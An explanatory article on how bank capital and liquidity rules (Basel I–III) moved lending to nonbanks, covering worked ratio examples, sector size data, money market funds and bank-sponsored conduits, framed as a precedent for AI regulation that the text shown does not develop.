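# Growth of shadow banking after bank capital and liquidity regulation, and its use as a precedent for AI developers

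## What is shadow banking, and what do the Basel rules require of banks?

Shadow banking is bank-like credit that firms supply outside the rules for banks. These firms include money market funds, finance companies, private credit funds and securitization vehicles (which pool loans and sell claims on them to investors). Regulators now call the activity nonbank financial intermediation and the firms nonbanks. Since 1988, the international Basel rules have required banks to fund part of their lending with their owners' money. Rules added after the financial crisis of 2007–09 also require banks to hold liquid assets against withdrawals. Both requirements raise the cost of lending through a bank, and part of the lending has moved to nonbanks. How much of it moved because of the rules, and who carries the risk now, are disputed. This history also serves as a precedent for considering whether risky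 AI work will move to developers outside the rules if governments regulate the largest ones.

### One loan, two lenders

Suppose a company wants to borrow $10 million for five years to build a warehouse. A bank can make the loan, and so can a private credit fund, which lends to companies directly and keeps the loans. Either way, the company gets $10 million and owes interest and principal on agreed dates. But the bank and the fund get the money they lend from different sources.

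The bank got most of its money from depositors. It owes them a fixed sum even if the company defaults, and many of them can withdraw at any time. The fund got its money from investors who bought stakes in it. Because they aren't owed a fixed sum, their stakes lose value if the company defaults. In a typical private credit fund, investors also commit their money for years and cannot withdraw it early.

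The two lenders also have different backstops, meaning promises of money in a crisis. If the bank fails, deposit insurance repays its household depositors up to a limit. If the bank is sound but short of cash, the central bank will ordinarily lend to it. The fund's investors have no insurance, and the fund has no standing right to borrow from the central bank.

Other nonbanks have funders who can withdraw sooner. A money market fund holds short-term debt and lets its investors withdraw daily, so many treat its shares as a substitute for a bank deposit. A finance company may fund three-year car loans with debt that falls due in weeks. Funders can therefore leave some shadow banks overnight and others hardly at all, and much of the argument over the dangers of shadow banking depends on which kind is growing.

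### Why states insure deposits and then regulate banks

Suppose a small bank has $100 million of assets, made up of $80 million of five-year loans to companies and $20 million of government bonds. It has raised $50 million from insured household deposits, $25 million from uninsured company deposits, $6 million from other financial firms that want it back within a month, and $10 million by selling its own five-year bonds. The remaining $9 million is common equity, the owners' stake.

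This bank practises maturity transformation, which means it funds long-term loans with money that its funders can withdraw at short notice. They can withdraw $81 million of its $100 million within a month. In ordinary times this is harmless because new deposits roughly replace withdrawals. It is also useful, because the company gets a five-year loan while the household keeps ready access to its cash. The bank is also leveraged, with assets about eleven times its equity. A 9% fall in the value of the assets wipes out the owners' equity, and any further loss falls on people who lent to the bank.

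If a rumour sets off withdrawals, the bank can pay the first $20 million by selling its government bonds. After that it has to sell loans in a hurry, to buyers who know little about the borrowers. If they pay 70 cents on the dollar, the loans bring in $56 million, and the bank has $76 million to meet the $81 million that short-term funders can withdraw. Those who withdraw early are paid in full, the last in line are $5 million short, and the holders of the bank's long-term bonds get nothing. Had everyone waited, the companies might have repaid every loan in full. So even a depositor who thinks the bank is sound has reason to withdraw if they suspect others will. A run happens when many short-term funders withdraw at once because each fears being last.

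Deposit insurance removes the household's reason to run, but insured depositors also no longer need to care what the bank does with their money. The owners keep all the profit on a risky loan and lose at most their $9 million, while the state, as insurer, covers much of any further loss. A private insurer would set conditions to limit that risk, and bank regulation serves the same purpose. A capital requirement makes more of the owners' money available to absorb losses before the insurer pays, and a liquidity requirement gives the bank more time before it has to sell loans.

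By this reasoning, a fund with no insured depositors needs no such rules, but only if the state does not rescue its investors anyway.

### From Basel I to Basel III

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the international rules for banks. The central bank governors of ten large economies created it at the end of 1974, after Bankhaus Herstatt failed in West Germany. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. Its standards are not law, but members agree to write them into national rules for their internationally active banks, and may go beyond them.

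Basel I, the 1988 accord, followed the Latin American debt crisis, when supervisors saw the capital of the big international banks shrinking as their risks grew. The Basel Committee also wanted to end the disadvantage that banks faced when their own country demanded more capital than its neighbours. So the Committee was worried from the start about business moving to less regulated lenders, though the lenders it had in mind were foreign banks. The accord required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A risk weight is a percentage by which the bank multiplies an asset before applying the capital requirement, so that a safe asset needs less capital than a risky one.

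Basel II, published in 2004, was meant to make the weights follow risk more closely. Its three "pillars" were minimum capital, review by supervisors, and public disclosure. With their supervisor's approval, banks could rate their own borrowers and calculate their capital requirements from those ratings. The Committee later found a worrying degree of variation in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets, and at the height of the crisis many people stopped believing the capital ratios that banks reported.

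According to the Basel Committee, banks entered that crisis with too much leverage and too little liquidity. Basel III, agreed in 2010 and completed in 2017, addressed both problems. It raised the share of capital that has to be common equity and added capital buffers, a leverage ratio that ignores risk weights, and two liquidity ratios. The net stable funding ratio, one of the two liquidity ratios, was the slowest of these measures to arrive. The Committee proposed it in 2009 and set it to become a minimum standard by 2018 (Basel Committee, 2014).

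### The ratios, worked through

The table shows the small bank's balance sheet and the factors the rules assign to each line. The risk weight on company loans varies with the borrower, and the example uses 100%. It also uses a stable-funding factor of 5% for the government bonds.

| Item | $ million | Risk weight | Assumed to leave in 30 days | Stable-funding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans, five years | 80 | 100% | – | 85% (needed) |
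| Top-rated government bonds | 20 | 0% | – | 5% (needed) |
| Insured household deposits | 50 | – | 5% | 95% (supplied) |
| Uninsured company deposits | 25 | – | 40% | 50% (supplied) |
| Borrowing from financial firms, under a month | 6 | – | 100% | 0% (supplied) |
| The bank's own five-year bonds | 10 | – | – | 100% (supplied) |
| Common equity | 9 | – | – | 100% (supplied) |

**Risk-based capital.** Under the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for credit risk*, a claim on a government rated AA– or better has a weight of 0%, and a claim on one rated below B– has a weight of 150%. Leaving aside market and operational risk, which add to the total, the small bank's sum is:

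Risk-weighted assets = (80 × 100%) + (20 × 0%) = 80

Common equity ratio = common equity ÷ risk-weighted assets = 9 ÷ 80 = 11.25%

The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets minimums of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets for common equity, 6% for Tier 1 capital and 8% for total capital. Tier 1 consists of common equity and other instruments that absorb losses while the bank stays open, and total capital adds some long-term debt that ranks behind depositors. Banks must also hold a conservation buffer of 2.5% in common equity. A bank that draws on the buffer can keep operating but must hold back profits. If its common equity ratio is between 5.125% and 5.75%, for instance, it must keep 80% of its earnings. National authorities can add up to 2.5% more during a credit boom, and the largest global banks must hold an extra 1% to 3.5%.

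The small bank's only capital is common equity, so its common equity must cover the full 8% plus 2.5%, or $8.4 million. It has $9 million. The warehouse loan accounts for $1.05 million of the requirement. A private credit fund making the same loan faces no Basel minimum.

Banks that use their own models also face an output floor. Their risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. In the Committee's illustration, a bank's risk-weighted assets are 76 under its own models and 140 under the standard weights. The floor is 72.5% of 140, so the bank has to use 101.5.

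**Leverage ratio.** The Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio* is a cruder check, with a minimum of 3%:

Leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital ÷ total exposure = 9 ÷ 100 = 9%

Total exposure covers all assets, plus derivatives and commitments off the balance sheet, whatever their risk. The small bank passes easily because most of its assets carry a full risk weight. If it held only top-rated government bonds, its risk-weighted assets for credit would be zero and it would need no capital against them, but the leverage ratio would still require $3 million.

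**Liquidity coverage ratio.** This ratio deals with the run. The Basel Committee's *Liquidity Coverage Ratio* requires enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of a crisis that hits the bank and the market together:

Liquidity coverage ratio = liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days, at least 100%

The Basel Committee sets the share of each kind of funding that a bank must assume it will lose. Incoming payments can offset at most 75% of these outflows, and the example assumes the bank receives none.

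Outflows = (50 × 5%) + (25 × 40%) + (6 × 100%) = 18.5

Ratio = 20 ÷ 18.5 = 108%

In a crisis, the bank may spend its liquid assets and fall below 100%, which is sensible because the reserve can protect the bank only if the bank is allowed to use it.

**Net stable funding ratio.** The horizon of the Basel Committee's *Net stable funding ratio* is a year instead of a month:

Net stable funding ratio = available stable funding ÷ required stable funding, at least 100%

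Available = 9 + 10 + (50 × 95%) + (25 × 50%) + (6 × 0%) = 79

Required = (80 × 85%) + (20 × 5%) = 69

Ratio = 79 ÷ 69 = 114%

Now suppose that $10 million of household deposits leave and the bank replaces them with one-month borrowing from other financial firms. The capital ratios don't change, because the bank's assets and equity are the same. But its 30-day outflows rise to $28 million and its liquidity coverage ratio drops to 71%, so it is $8 million short of the liquid assets it needs. Its net stable funding ratio falls to 101%. Capital rules make it expensive for a bank to hold risky assets, while liquidity rules make it expensive to rely on funding that can leave quickly. The two sets of rules can therefore push different kinds of business out of banks, so evidence about the effects of one is weak evidence about the effects of the other.

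### Where the rules stop

The regulatory perimeter is the legal line between the firms that a set of rules covers and those it does not. All the ratios above are entity-based rules, which apply to a firm because of what it is, here a bank, and cover the whole firm, including its subsidiaries. An activity-based rule applies to anyone who carries out a particular activity. For example, a rule that anyone lending against shares must take collateral worth more than the loan would apply to both the bank and the fund.

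It makes sense to regulate banks as entities because the risk of a run comes from the whole balance sheet rather than any single loan. A rule about warehouse loans would miss the danger of holding $80 million of assets that are slow to turn into cash against $81 million of funding that can be withdrawn quickly. The weakness of regulating entities is that the same loan escapes the rules when a different kind of firm makes it. Firms exploit this through regulatory arbitrage, which means changing the legal form or location of an activity to lower its regulatory cost while keeping its economic substance much the same.

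### How large is the sector?

The figures people usually quote come from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. According to its *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025), nonbanks held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets. Banks held $191.3 trillion, or 38%. Nonbank assets grew 9.4% that year and bank assets 4.7%.

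The $256.8 trillion figure is close to useless as a measure of shadow banking because it counts every financial institution except banks, central banks and public financial institutions. It therefore includes insurers and pension funds, and a pension fund that owns shares and will pay its members in thirty years is not doing what a bank does. The Financial Stability Board (2025) puts the total without pension funds, insurers and a small group of auxiliary firms at $169.4 trillion, about a third lower, but even that includes funds that only own shares. Share funds grew 22.4% in 2024, and more than 85% of that growth came from higher share prices. Rising share prices can therefore look like an expansion of shadow banking on the broad measure even if no nonbank makes a new loan. The gap in growth between nonbanks and banks is not a steady trend either. From 2018 to 2023, banks grew slightly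 faster, at 6.3% a year against 5.9% for nonbanks.

The Board's narrow measure is better because it counts only nonbanks whose role in supplying credit could create bank-like risks, and it sorts them by what they do instead of by legal form. At the end of 2024, these nonbanks held $76.3 trillion, or 15.4% of financial assets.

| What the nonbanks do | Typical firms | $ trillion | Growth in 2024 |
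|---|---|---|---|
| Invest money that investors can pull out in a run | Money market, bond and mixed funds | 58.1 | 15.1% |
| Lend with short-term funding | Finance and leasing companies | 6.1 | 5.5% |
| Securitize loans | Securitization vehicles | 5.3 | 4.3% |
| Deal in markets with short-term funding | Broker-dealers | 4.9 | 5.8% |
| Insure or guarantee credit | Credit insurers | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| Not allocated | Other auxiliary firms | 1.7 | 4.5% |
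| Total | | 76.3 | 12.7% |

The Financial Stability Board warns that this number may overstate the danger, because authorities classify firms as though no safeguards were in place. Investment funds make up three quarters of it, while finance companies, the nonbanks most like banks, make up only 8%. The number also leaves out most private credit, because many of the funds borrow little and cannot suffer a run. The best official measure of shadow banking therefore omits much of the lending that people have in mind when they say that business has left the banks. National authorities could find only about $0.5 trillion of private credit in their own data, while commercial estimates run from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

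These were still the latest figures in late November 2026. The Financial Stability Board had last updated its data page on 17 December 2025, and its *FSB Work Programme for 2026* (2026) listed the next release, a "Global Monitoring Dashboard", for December 2026.

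## Why does a rule on banks move lending to other firms?

A capital requirement moves a loan out of a bank when it raises the bank's cost of making that loan above another lender's. The amount of lending that moves therefore depends on how much the requirement adds to the bank's cost and how far that cost was below its cheapest competitor's before the requirement.

### What more equity costs a bank

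A bank funds each dollar it lends partly with equity and partly with debt:

Funding cost = equity share × cost of equity + debt share × after-tax cost of debt

The cost of equity is the return that shareholders expect. The cost of debt is taken after tax because companies can deduct interest from their taxable profit but can't deduct dividends. When regulators raise the equity share, each extra cent of equity replaces a cent of debt, so:

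Added cost per dollar lent = rise in required equity × (cost of equity − after-tax cost of debt)

Suppose shareholders expect 10% and the bank borrows at 5%, which is 4% after a 20% tax. The gap is 6 points. A rule that demands 4 more points of equity adds 4% × 6% = 0.24 percentage points, and a bank that passes on the whole cost adds 0.24 points to the loan rate. On the $10 million warehouse loan that is $24,000 a year. (Strictly, the bank also pays tax on the extra interest, so it would have to charge about 0.30 points to leave its shareholders no worse off.)

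A bank that could undercut a private credit fund by 0.5 percentage points before the rule still makes the loan, but one with an advantage of only 0.2 points loses it to the fund. The same rule can therefore move nearly all of one type of lending out of banks and barely affect another.

### The Modigliani-Miller objection

The formula holds the cost of equity fixed while the bank takes on more equity. Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues (2013), in *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation*, consider this a plain mistake. They rely on Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller's 1958 theorem. Without taxes, subsidies and other frictions, a firm's mix of debt and equity determines who bears the risk of its assets but doesn't change the total risk, so it doesn't change the total cost of funding.

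In one example, a bank gets 10% of its funding from equity and the rest from debt. Its shareholders expect a 15% return and its lenders charge 5%, so its average funding cost is 10% × 15% + 90% × 5% = 6%. If the bank moves to 20% equity and shareholders still expect 15%, the average rises to 7%. But the extra equity halves the shareholders' risk, because a 1% fall in the value of the bank's assets now costs them 5% of their stake instead of 10%. They should therefore ask for half the premium over safe debt, 5 points instead of 10, which lowers the return they expect to 10%. The average cost is then 20% × 10% + 80% × 5%, which is again 6%.

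Nobody can check this precisely because, as Admati and colleagues concede, returns are so volatile that estimating an expected return to within a few points takes hundreds of years of data. Kashyap, Stein and Hanson (2010) provide some indirect support in *An Analysis of the Impact of “Substantially Heightened” Capital Requirements*, where they found that the shares of banks with less debt are less volatile and move less with the stock market.

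Taxes and subsidies both favour bank debt over equity. At an interest rate of 7% and a tax rate of 35%, a dollar of debt saves about 2.5 cents of tax a year, which the bank loses if it replaces that dollar with equity. State guarantees add a small subsidy to every dollar of debt, because creditors who expect a rescue charge the bank less interest than its risk warrants. More equity makes the bank safer, but the benefit goes to the taxpayers behind the guarantee, and the interest rate the bank pays barely falls.

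Some short-term bank debt is also cheap because people can use it much like money. DeAngelo and Stulz (2013) take this argument furthest in *Why High Leverage is Optimal for Banks*, arguing that it might be best for a bank to fund itself entirely with deposits. Admati and colleagues answer that this works only if an additional dollar of deposits is always worth more than it costs to provide, and if riskless assets back all the deposits. They add that large banks also borrow a lot in ordinary debt markets, and could replace that debt with equity without changing their deposits.

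What survives of the formula is a smaller gap:

Added cost per dollar lent = rise in required equity × (tax saving + guarantee subsidy + money premium, per dollar of debt replaced)

Kashyap and colleagues estimated these terms without the guarantee. If equity replaces long-term debt, only the tax saving counts, and each extra point of equity adds 0.025 points to loan rates. If it replaces short-term debt, each point adds 0.035. Their overall range is 0.25 to 0.45 points for a ten-point rise in the requirement. For the four-point rise above, that is 0.10 to 0.18 points, instead of 0.24.

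Admati and colleagues don't dispute that banks bear a cost of this kind, but they argue that it is private rather than social, because the public gains what the bank loses in tax savings and subsidies. That seems right as an argument about how much capital society should want banks to have. Lending may still move to other firms, though, because a bank deciding whether to match a rival's price looks at its own costs.

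### Why a tenth of a point can be enough

Banks fight hard against higher requirements even though the cost seems small. Kashyap and colleagues attribute this to competition. A carmaker can survive slightly more expensive funding because buyers also care about the brand and the engineering. In many kinds of lending, cheap funding is nearly the only advantage a bank has, so a bank that pays 0.2 percentage points more than its rivals may lose most of its business.

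After US states lifted limits on where banks could open branches, competition increased and banks took on more debt relative to equity. The banks that had relied least on debt changed the most. Small banks also hold more capital than large ones, perhaps because their borrowers depend on a relationship with the lender and won't leave over a small difference in price. If so, a capital rule should push standard loans for large companies out of banks before it pushes out a local bank's loans to shops it has known for years.

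The Clearing House Association, a group owned by large banks, paid for this research. The warning about lending moving to other firms suited the funder, but the work is easier to trust because it also found that higher requirements would barely raise loan rates, which was not in the funder's interest.

How quickly a bank must raise its capital also affects how much lending moves. Kashyap and colleagues separate the lasting cost of holding equity from the one-off cost of raising it. Investors may take a share issue as a sign that managers think the shares are overpriced, so a bank told to raise its capital ratio quickly from 8% to 12% may prefer to cut lending. If it has years to adjust, it can build equity by keeping its profits instead of paying them out. Admati and colleagues blame the owners' incentives more than the market. In a heavily indebted bank, much of the benefit of new equity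 goes to creditors, so shareholders would rather shrink the bank. Because a bank can meet a ratio by selling assets, Admati and colleagues want regulators to stop dividends and require a dollar amount of new equity. On either account, some lending moves because of how regulators introduce a rule, not because of the final level of the requirement.

### Shedding the measured part of the risk

A bank can pay for the equity or give up the loan. David Jones, a Federal Reserve economist, described a third option in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000). Capital rules measure risk crudely, so a bank can keep most of the risk and get rid of the part the rules count. Jones called this regulatory capital arbitrage.

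A bank's simplest response to a capital rule is to choose which loans to keep. Basel I gave almost every company loan a risk weight of 100%, so a loan to a very safe company required as much capital as a loan to a risky one but earned less interest. A bank could sell the safe loans and keep the risky ones, and its capital ratio would stay the same or improve even though its remaining loans were riskier on average.

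Securitization let a bank reduce its required capital while keeping nearly all the risk of its loans. In an invented example, a bank has $100 million of car loans, on which losses almost never exceed $3 million. Under Basel I it must hold $8 million of capital. The bank then sells the loans to a vehicle but promises to absorb the first $3 million of losses. Investors in the vehicle bear only losses above that amount, which are rare. Even if the bank must hold a dollar of capital for every dollar it promises, its requirement falls to $3 million. Jones also described arrangements in which the vehicle made the loans itself. The bank's promise then counted as an ordinary guarantee, which required capital of only 8% of its face value, or $240,000.

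Jones did not think this arbitrage was always harmful. It works as a safety valve where a requirement is far higher than an activity's real risk justifies. But it also means that a rising capital ratio doesn't by itself show that a bank has become safer.

### Three ways for a loan to leave

"Lending left the banks" can therefore describe quite different events:

- **Sale.** The bank makes the warehouse loan and sells it outright. The buyer bears any loss, and the bank's risk falls along with its requirement.
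- **Affiliate.** The bank moves the loan to a vehicle it sponsors and promises to cover losses or supply cash. The requirement falls and the bank remains liable.
- **New lender.** The company borrows from a private credit fund and the bank never makes the loan. The bank has no exposure unless it also lends to the fund.

Before 2007, banks set up affiliates called conduits, which bought long-term assets with short-term debt. Admati and colleagues quote a calculation by Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez of the gain to banks. Conduits let banks avoid an 8% capital requirement. If equity cost 5 percentage points more than debt, this saved 0.40 points on each dollar invested, turning a loss of 0.30 points into a profit of 0.10.

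Admati and colleagues object that the calculation ignores who bears the risk. By the same logic, an A-rated firm could borrow at 6%, buy B-rated debt with an expected return of 7.5%, and call the difference pure profit. Their criticism of the valuation is fair. If shareholders stood behind the conduit, they needed to be paid for that risk, and 0.10 points may not have been enough. The criticism matters less for explaining why banks set up conduits, since a banker who judges deals this way will set one up whether or not the method is sound.

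Admati and colleagues also disagree with Kashyap and colleagues about which shift in lending is more worrying. Admati and colleagues point out that the shadow banks that did the damage in 2007–08 depended on guarantees from regulated banks. Supervisors could have put these shadow banks on the regulated banks' balance sheets or, if they accepted that the shadow banks were independent, applied the limits on large exposures to a single party. Many independent hedge funds, which generally had much less debt than banks, failed in the same crisis with little effect on anyone else. Kashyap and colleagues assume that regulators can close the loopholes that allowed those guarantees, and worry more about credit that leaves the banks altogether. The crisis supports Admati and colleagues on what went wrong then, but it is weaker evidence about independent lenders with a much larger share of credit or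 more debt of their own.

### Can a tighter rule make the system riskier?

*Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation* (Plantin, 2014) presents a model in which a rule on banks can move lending to other firms. Households keep their savings as claims on a bank and use them to buy goods from a producer. If the bank's loans go bad, households have less to spend and the producer has to change its plans at a cost. The bank borrows against its loans because it sometimes has a profitable investment elsewhere and needs cash for it. Since it doesn't bear the producer's cost, it borrows more than is good for everyone, and a regulator caps the borrowing.

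In the model, the bank can then sell further claims on its loans to a money market fund without the regulator seeing. The fund can't tell whether the bank is selling because it has a good use for the money or because it knows the loans are bad, so the fund pays a low price.

Suppose a bank's loans are good with a probability of 90% and the bank has a profitable use for cash half the time. (These numbers are illustrative, not Plantin's.) A claim that pays $1 if the loans are good raises 90 cents where the regulator can see the borrowing, because there the bank has committed to borrow the same amount whatever it learns about its loans. In the hidden market, a bank with good loans sells only if it needs the cash, while a bank with bad loans always sells. The first case happens 45% of the time and the second 10%, so the fund pays 45/55, or about 82 cents. If the regulator tightens the cap by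 one claim, the bank has to sell 1.1 hidden claims to raise the same cash, and households end up with more risk.

This holds only over a middle range. If the cap is loose enough, the bank doesn't use the hidden market, and if it is tight enough, the bank has already sold everything it can there. So Plantin finds that a regulator should avoid the middle. Where bank losses do moderate harm, the best policy is to loosen the cap until hidden trading stops. Where they do great harm, it may be better to set the cap so tight that the bank, whenever it uses the hidden market, sells everything it has left there. The bank is then very safe when it stays out of that market, so a tight cap is better if the bank is unlikely to use it. And if the cap was too tight to begin with, shadow banking can be useful, much as Jones suggested, provided the fund's suspicions don't lower the price too much.

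Plantin's result that a tighter cap can backfire depends on two assumptions. The first is that the regulator cannot see the trades, but Admati and colleagues deny that this was true of the vehicles of 2007. The second is about the cost of hidden trading. When Plantin replaces the fund's suspicion with a trading cost that rises with volume, a tighter cap backfires only if that cost rises slowly compared with the fall in returns on the bank's other investments. The model shows when a tighter rule could backfire, but estimating how likely that is requires models fitted to data, such as Begenau and Landvoigt's.

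Hanson, Kashyap and Stein (2011), in *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation*, raise a similar concern, but their argument doesn't depend on hidden trades. They start with a bank that has $100 of assets and $6 of capital, and loses $2. It can restore its 6% ratio by raising $2 of capital or by shrinking its assets to $66.67. A supervisor looking only at that bank has no reason to care which it does. But if many firms shrink at once, asset prices fall and borrowers can't get new loans. Each firm ignores the harm its forced sales do to others holding the same assets, so each takes on too much short-term debt beforehand.

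This argument doesn't depend on deposit insurance, so it applies to any firm that funds assets of this kind with short-term debt. A rule that covers only banks may make each bank safer while credit moves to investors who borrow heavily and overnight. Hanson and colleagues conclude that regulators should extend the rules to firms outside banking that pose the same danger, rather than keep bank requirements low. By their reasoning, a fund is much less of a concern if it borrows little and its investors can't withdraw for years.

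### When does leakage defeat a rule?

Whether a rule still helps after some lending has moved comes down to a comparison of losses. Suppose banks hold loans of L and the rule makes them give up D. Nonbanks take up a share m of D, which is the leakage, and nobody makes the rest of the loans. Let b be the expected loss to the whole system per dollar of bank lending before the rule, c the same loss after it, and n the loss per dollar lent by nonbanks. The rule reduces total expected losses if:

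bL > c(L − D) + nmD

After rearranging, it fails only if n is greater than (bL − c(L − D)) ÷ mD. In the table's invented numbers, L is 100 and the rule cuts the loss per dollar at banks from 2% to 1.5%.

| Lending banks give up (D) | Share nonbanks take up (m) | The rule fails if nonbank losses (n) exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | one third | 19.5% |
| 10 | all | 6.5% |
| 50 | one third | 7.5% |
| 50 | all | 2.5% |

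If banks give up a tenth of their lending and nonbanks take up a third of that, nonbank loans would have to be about ten times as dangerous as bank loans were before the rule for total risk to rise. Even if nonbanks take up the whole tenth, their loans could be much more dangerous than the old bank loans without raising total risk, because the 90% of lending that stays with banks has become safer. If banks give up half their lending and nonbanks take up all of it, nonbank loans need to be only slightly more dangerous for total risk to rise. A high leakage share alone therefore doesn't show that a rule does more harm than good. Economists have measured this share, m, after actual changes in capital requirements, but it means little without D and n.

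The loss n is the hardest term to estimate. It has to include forced sales and rescues as well as unpaid loans, and most of that cost comes in rare crises. If a bank has guaranteed the loans it moved to an affiliate, the bank bears their losses, which belong in the sum even though its capital ratio leaves them out. The test also puts no value on the loss of loans that nobody makes, which may be a cost to the borrowers or, if the loans would have been bad, a saving.

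If banks shed their safest loans, as Jones described, the loans they keep are worse on average, which also affects c, the loss rate at banks. Suppose c is 1.7% instead of 1.5% as a result. With D at 10 and full leakage, the rule then fails once nonbank losses exceed 4.7%, down from 6.5%.

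## How did money market funds and bank-sponsored vehicles grow before 2008?

The first US money market fund opened in 1972, sixteen years before Basel I, which is too early for capital rules to have pushed the business out of banks. The funds grew in response to a different rule, a cap on the interest that banks could pay depositors. Capital rules matter more in explaining the conduits that banks later sponsored, which sold short-term debt to money market funds.

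### Regulation Q and the first money market funds

The US Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on deposits that customers could withdraw on demand, and required the Federal Reserve to limit rates on other deposits. The Federal Reserve's rule became known as Regulation Q. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) describes an influential theory that banks helped cause the Depression by competing too hard for deposits and then buying risky securities to cover the interest.

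The cap on deposit interest rates hardly mattered for three decades. In 1936 Treasury bills paid less than 0.25%, while banks could pay up to 2.5% on savings deposits. In 1955 bills paid 1.75% and the cap was still 2.5%. But by 1966 bills paid nearly 5%. The Federal Reserve kept raising its limits, and that September Congress extended rate controls to the savings banks and savings and loan associations that financed much of the country's housing. Banks competed for depositors by offering free toasters and umbrellas instead of higher rates.

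Money market funds gave savers market interest rates by pooling their money to buy Treasury bills, large bank certificates of deposit and commercial paper (short-term IOUs from companies), then passing on the interest after costs. Few households could buy these directly, because from 1969 the minimum purchase of Treasury bills was $10,000 and most other instruments required at least $25,000. In December 1978 a saver with $5,000 could earn about $260 a year at a savings and loan, where interest was capped at 5.25%, or nearly $500 at the yield on the largest money market funds. Most funds also let investors write checks for $500 or more.

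In 1979, Cook and Duffield's *Money Market Mutual Funds* estimated what an investor in the five largest funds could expect to earn after costs. The table compares these estimates with the 5.25% interest rate cap on savings deposits at savings and loans.

| Period | Expected fund yield | Cap | Total assets of money market funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 to mid-1977 | 4.1–5.3% | 5.25% | Flat at $3–4 billion |
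| Late 1977 to early 1978 | 6.0–6.3% | 5.25% | Growing by about $0.5 billion a month |
| Summer 1978 | 7.3–7.5% | 5.25% | Growing by about $0.5 billion a month |
| January to April 1979 | 9.3–9.6% | 5.25% | Growing by more than $2 billion a month |

The timing suggests that savers were escaping the cap on bank deposit rates. *Depository disintermediation and the equilibrium quantity of money market mutual funds* (1991) likewise found that the gap between market rates and those rates affected the number of funds between 1971 and 1984.

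Cook and Duffield thought, with good reason, that the cap was only part of the explanation. Few investors left in 1976 and early 1977, when the funds paid less than a savings account. Institutions held 54% of fund shares at the end of 1978, and most could have bought Treasury bills directly. The average individual account, at $11,905, was also large enough to buy one, though many accounts were smaller. These investors seem to have wanted a cheap and convenient way to hold cash, and better computers may have made it affordable to record so many small transactions.

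Cook and Duffield correctly predicted that money market funds would outlive Regulation Q. Congress began phasing out the interest-rate caps on savings deposits in 1980 and let banks offer market-rate accounts in 1982, yet the number of funds rose from 90 in 1980 to 649 in 1990, according to Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025). Regulation may still have helped the funds grow, because banks had to keep reserves against some deposits at the Federal Reserve, where they earned no interest. Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve's chairman, asked Congress in 1981 to put the same requirement on money market funds, but Congress refused.

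US authorities had several chances to bring money market funds inside the regulatory perimeter. Henderson argues in *To Regulate or Not to Regulate* that regulators' decision not to limit the funds in 1976 left policymakers with fewer options later. In 1979 the Justice Department declined to treat fund investors as depositors because they owned shares and bore the risk of losses, even if they could write checks. This reasoning applied only as long as nobody rescued investors from those losses.

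Money market funds put some of their money back into banks by buying certificates of deposit from large banks but not from small ones. Small banks therefore lost deposits, while large banks borrowed the money back at market rates. By the 2000s the funds were also lending to banks' off-balance-sheet vehicles.

### How a conduit worked

A bank might set up a conduit, a vehicle that holds $1 billion of loans or highly rated securities with three to five years to run. The conduit pays for these assets by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt secured on the assets and usually due within 30 days. When the paper falls due, the conduit repays it by selling more. The main buyers are money market funds, which by law can hold only highly rated debt. The conduit therefore performs maturity transformation as a bank does, but without insured deposits.

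The best evidence on this market comes from *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013), which uses reports by the rating agency Moody's on all 938 conduits it rated between January 2001 and December 2009. According to market participants, these were effectively all the conduits that existed. At the start of 2007, 301 conduits had $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding, and commercial banks sponsored 74% of it. Citigroup's conduits had issued $93 billion, slightly more than the bank's Tier 1 capital. Conduits sponsored by ABN Amro, a Dutch bank, had issued $69 billion, more than twice the bank's $31 billion of Tier 1 capital.

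A money market fund would not lend for 30 days against five-year assets unless someone promised to repay it. Sponsors used four types of guarantee:

| Guarantee, strongest first | What the sponsor promises | Share of paper, January 2007 | Share of that paper in default by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | To repay maturing paper whatever the assets are worth | 13% | 0% |
| Liquidity | To repay maturing paper unless the assets are in default | 61% | 0% |
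| Extendible notes | The same as a liquidity guarantee, but the conduit can first delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | 19% | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle (SIV) | The same as a liquidity guarantee, but the vehicle also has longer-term debt that the sponsor doesn't cover | 7% | 16.6% |

(The default column measures paper outstanding in July 2007. In an SIV, the guarantee usually covered only about a quarter of the vehicle's debts, according to Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2010), an earlier version of the same research.)

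In practice, a liquidity guarantee shifted much of the risk of bad assets to the bank, although it formally left that risk with investors. The guarantee applied only until the assets defaulted, but contracts usually defined default as a downgrade below investment grade or a delinquency rate above some threshold, and both tended to happen slowly. The typical paper outstanding had a maturity of 28 days, so a fund manager who heard bad news could wait a few weeks, collect full repayment from the bank and decline to lend again. This left the bank exposed to the losses by the time the assets met the definition of default.

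### What the guarantee saved in capital

US regulators accepted the formal distinction. They treated a credit guarantee like a loan on the bank's own balance sheet, and before 2004 they required no capital at all for a short-term liquidity guarantee. The requirement on $1 billion of assets with a 100% risk weight was:

Capital = $1 billion × share of the guarantee that counts × 100% × 8%

| How the bank holds or guarantees the assets | Share that counts | Capital required |
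|---|---|---|
| On its own balance sheet | 100% | $80 million |
| Credit guarantee | 100% | $80 million |
| Liquidity guarantee of up to one year, before the 2004 rule | 0% | None |
| Liquidity guarantee of up to one year, after the 2004 rule | 10% | $8 million |
| Liquidity guarantee of more than one year | 50% | $40 million |

US bank regulators set the 10% figure in a rule issued in July 2004, according to the OCC (2004), which supervises national banks. The Philadelphia Fed told its member banks that the 50% figure for longer guarantees would not change. Most conduits also had a credit guarantee that covered 5–10% of their assets and required full capital, so the saving before 2004 was 90–95% of the $80 million.

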